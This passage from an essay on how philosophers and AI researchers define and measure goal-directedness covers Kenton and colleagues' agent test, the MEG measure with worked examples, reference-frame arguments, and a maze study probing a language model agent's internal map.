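But the thermostat fails as well. If someone converts the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues accept this but point out that the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat counts as an agent together with the process that created it. They treat most trained AI systems the same way, because training adapts to the consequences of actions and the finished system usually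 doesn't. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

By this reasoning, a heart on its own would fail the test, because it would keep beating even if moving blood harmed the animal. A heart and natural selection together might pass, because hearts would have evolved differently if moving blood had been no use to animals. This is very close to Wright's account of functions.

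The test may also include some things that have no purpose. Suppose a stream forks around a boulder and a landslide blocks the left branch further down. The water backs up to the fork and the stream takes the right branch. If the landslide had blocked the right branch, the stream would have gone left. Its route depends on what each branch leads to, but hardly anyone would call it an agent. Kenton and colleagues warn that their algorithm can produce false positives, and their theorem avoids them by assuming that only decisions respond to consequences in this way. That assumption comes close to excluding everything without a purpose in advance.

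### How well a goal predicts, 2024

MacDermott and colleagues returned to Dennett's idea and proposed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how much a goal helps us predict a system's behaviour. To use it, we choose one variable to treat as the system's decision and another that the goal is about. Then, for each level of success, we find the most random behaviour that achieves it. Choosing the most random behaviour means we assume nothing about the system except its goal and how well it achieves that goal.

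For a single choice, this gives option d the probability

P(d) = e^(βU(d)) / Σ e^(βU(d′)),

where U(d) is the option's expected utility, the sum covers all the options, and β is a measure of competence. When β is 0 the system chooses at random, and when β is large it nearly always picks the best option. If there are N options, then

MEG = max over β of E[log P(d) − log(1/N)],

where E is the average over what the system actually does.

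For example, suppose that a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, which is −0.50. Predicting either direction with equal probability would give ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. Doubling every utility does not change the MEG, because β halves.

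They tested MEG on a simulated agent that had to cross a windy grid without going over a cliff. The more often they made it act at random, the lower it scored. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent's score for reaching the goal fell, because doing well at an easy task might be luck. When their algorithm instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the algorithm found a narrower goal of reaching only the nearest goal squares. We can't tell from the agent's path alone whether its goal was to reach those squares in particular or any of the goal squares.

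Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) lets us consider only goals about the consequences of actions, which avoids goals tailored to fit whatever a system does. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model's goals concerning its own text would not be very informative, because some utility function will fit any text it produces.

MEG's weakness is that it compares a goal only with chance. If we treat the direction the marble rolls as its decision and getting nearer the bottom as its goal, the marble scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. A stone's score depends on how many options we say it has. If lying still is its only option, N is 1 and it scores ln 1, which is 0. If we also list moving north, south, east or west, the stone still always stays, so it scores ln 5, or 1.61, for the goal of staying where it is.

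MacDermott and colleagues point out that a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69 for the goal of getting it. Giving such a mouse a negative score, as they suggest, would solve this problem. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine a harder case, in which a mouse, like the alchemists whose stone didn't exist, looks for cheese in a maze that contains none. No move brings the mouse closer to any cheese, so MEG gives it a score of 0. MacDermott and colleagues do say that something may have a goal even when there is no evidence for it. The marble shows that something without a goal can also get a high score.

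### Nineteen turns out of twenty

Imagine a small machine that repeatedly comes to a fork with one warm branch and one cool one. It turns towards the warmth 19 times out of 20. If it is aiming at warmth and makes a mistake 5 per cent of the time, the probability of its exact sequence of turns is

0.95¹⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.0189.

If it turns at random, with both directions equally likely, the probability of the 20 observed turns is 0.5²⁰, or about 0.00000095. The goal hypothesis makes the same turns about 20,000 times as probable.

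This exaggerates a little, because we chose the 5 per cent after seeing the result. The formula used by Orseau and colleagues instead averages over every possible error rate, which gives

∫₀¹ ε(1 − ε)¹⁹ dε = 1/420.

The goal hypothesis still predicts the turns better than a coin does, by about 2,500 to 1. In Dennett's terms, the pattern is real because a code based on the goal takes log₂ 420 bits, or about 8.7, while listing the turns one by one takes 20.

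But the plain rule "turn towards the warmer side", with a 5 per cent chance of a slip, gives every turn exactly the same probability as the goal does. The odds between them are therefore 1 to 1, and another million turns wouldn't change that. MEG doesn't help, because its score is just the logarithm of the odds for the goal over the coin. The machine scores 0.495 per turn, or 9.89 over twenty turns, and e^9.89 is about 20,000.

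Charging for complexity could break the tie, but the charge depends on how we describe the machine. Suppose that we record each turn as "towards warmth" or "away from warmth". The formula that Orseau and colleagues use for devices then treats the plain rule as one habit and also gives 1/420. Now suppose that we record the turns as "left" or "right", and that the warm branch was on each side ten times. The device has to learn two habits, one for warmth on the left and one for warmth on the right, and the formula gives

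1/11 × 1/110 = 1/1210.

The goal hypothesis is now ahead by nearly 3 to 1, although the machine has done nothing different.

We can test both descriptions by changing the maze so that the cool branch leads to a much warmer room. If the machine never learns to take that branch, it was not aiming for the warmest place, and the plain rule was right. If it does learn, the plain rule is wrong, but a longer rule, "take the branch that led to the most warmth before", will fit.

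We could always find a rule that fits as well as the goal does, even for people. A complete description of the woman's brain would presumably predict her route at least as well as her wish for milk does, yet she would still be going for milk. Nothing will have a purpose if we let any mechanism compete with the goal, but purposes will be easy to find if we allow only very simple ones. Whether the machine has a purpose therefore depends on which mechanisms we allow as rivals and how heavily we penalize their complexity.

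The choice of rival hypotheses matters less for the planet. Suppose an astronomer divides the sky into 1,000 equal regions and predicts each night which one the planet will be in, on the hypothesis that the planet aims to keep its action stationary. After 100 correct predictions, this hypothesis beats random guessing by 10³⁰⁰ to 1. But Newton's law leads to the same equations, so it predicts the planet's position equally well.

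Describing the planet's motion by a goal is no simpler, because the two endpoints take six numbers to specify, as many as a position and a velocity. Changing the circumstances doesn't reveal a goal either. If a collision sent the planet on a course into its star, it would keep accelerating towards the star. Unlike the woman's brain, the planet has a mechanism with a short, complete and well-known description, so a goal adds nothing.

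### Choosing a frame, 2025 and 2026

Abel and colleagues argue that no measure can avoid such choices. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to what it senses. They say each of these conditions depends on a "reference frame", a set of choices made before the measurement. For example, the physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. One could even say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Rejecting that goal as meaningless requires some principle, and they think the choice of principle is arbitrary.

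Kenton and colleagues had already accepted part of this, since their algorithm gives different answers for different sets of variables. One of their examples is a learning program with an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates how good they are. A detailed model of this program contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains only one.

These examples show that the verdict depends on earlier choices, but not that the choices are arbitrary. Whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on who eats it, but once we specify who, the answer is not up to us. Physicists also measure speed relative to a frame, and they have rules for converting it from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues have no such rules yet, and they say they have not given a formal proof.

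One could choose the frame that predicts or explains best, as Dennett might. This seems sensible, but which frame is best depends on what we want to predict and how much effort we can spend on it. Unless we can settle those questions without referring to the interpreter's purposes, the definition of purpose will depend on them.

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measure only shows how well a system fits the framework we use to describe it. They ask whether a mouse wants cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger. The same question arose for the agent on the windy grid. But we can answer at least some of it for the mouse by swapping the cheese for another piece and seeing whether the mouse still comes.

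They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights, but it did no better than chance. They infer that networks don't encode their goals directly. This evidence is weak because a different classifier might have succeeded, as they partly acknowledge. Both tasks also consisted of sorting points into two groups, so it is doubtful whether the networks had different goals in any interesting sense.

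Other recent work has tried to improve the measures. As Rajcic and Søgaard explain, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025 that we first test what a system can do, then compare its behaviour with the best those abilities allow. This should help distinguish a system that isn't trying from one that isn't able. In the same year, Alexis Bellot and colleagues proved strict limits on what we can infer about a system's goals if its picture of the world is wrong, as with the woman who doesn't know that her shop burned down last night.

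Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore looked inside a system as well as at its behaviour. They gave a language model a text map of a maze and told it to reach a goal square. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

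They then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the useless key on 17 per cent of its runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. From these moves alone, we might say that the model had a slight desire for keys, misunderstood the maze, or was easily distracted.

Arghal and colleagues trained other programs to read the model's internal activity and find out what information it was using. They recovered a rough map, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This method could help distinguish a mistaken belief from an unexpected goal. But the researchers knew which square to look for because they had told the model to go there.

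*Defining AI Agents* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) grades purpose in AI systems on a scale based partly on how American courts think about intent. A system is at level 0 if it only reacts and has no representation of a goal, at level 1 if it can state a goal but is easily diverted from it, and at level 2 if it keeps to its goal for a short time or within a single context. A scale like this may be useful to a regulator, but an examiner must already know a system's goal to tell whether something has diverted the system from it.
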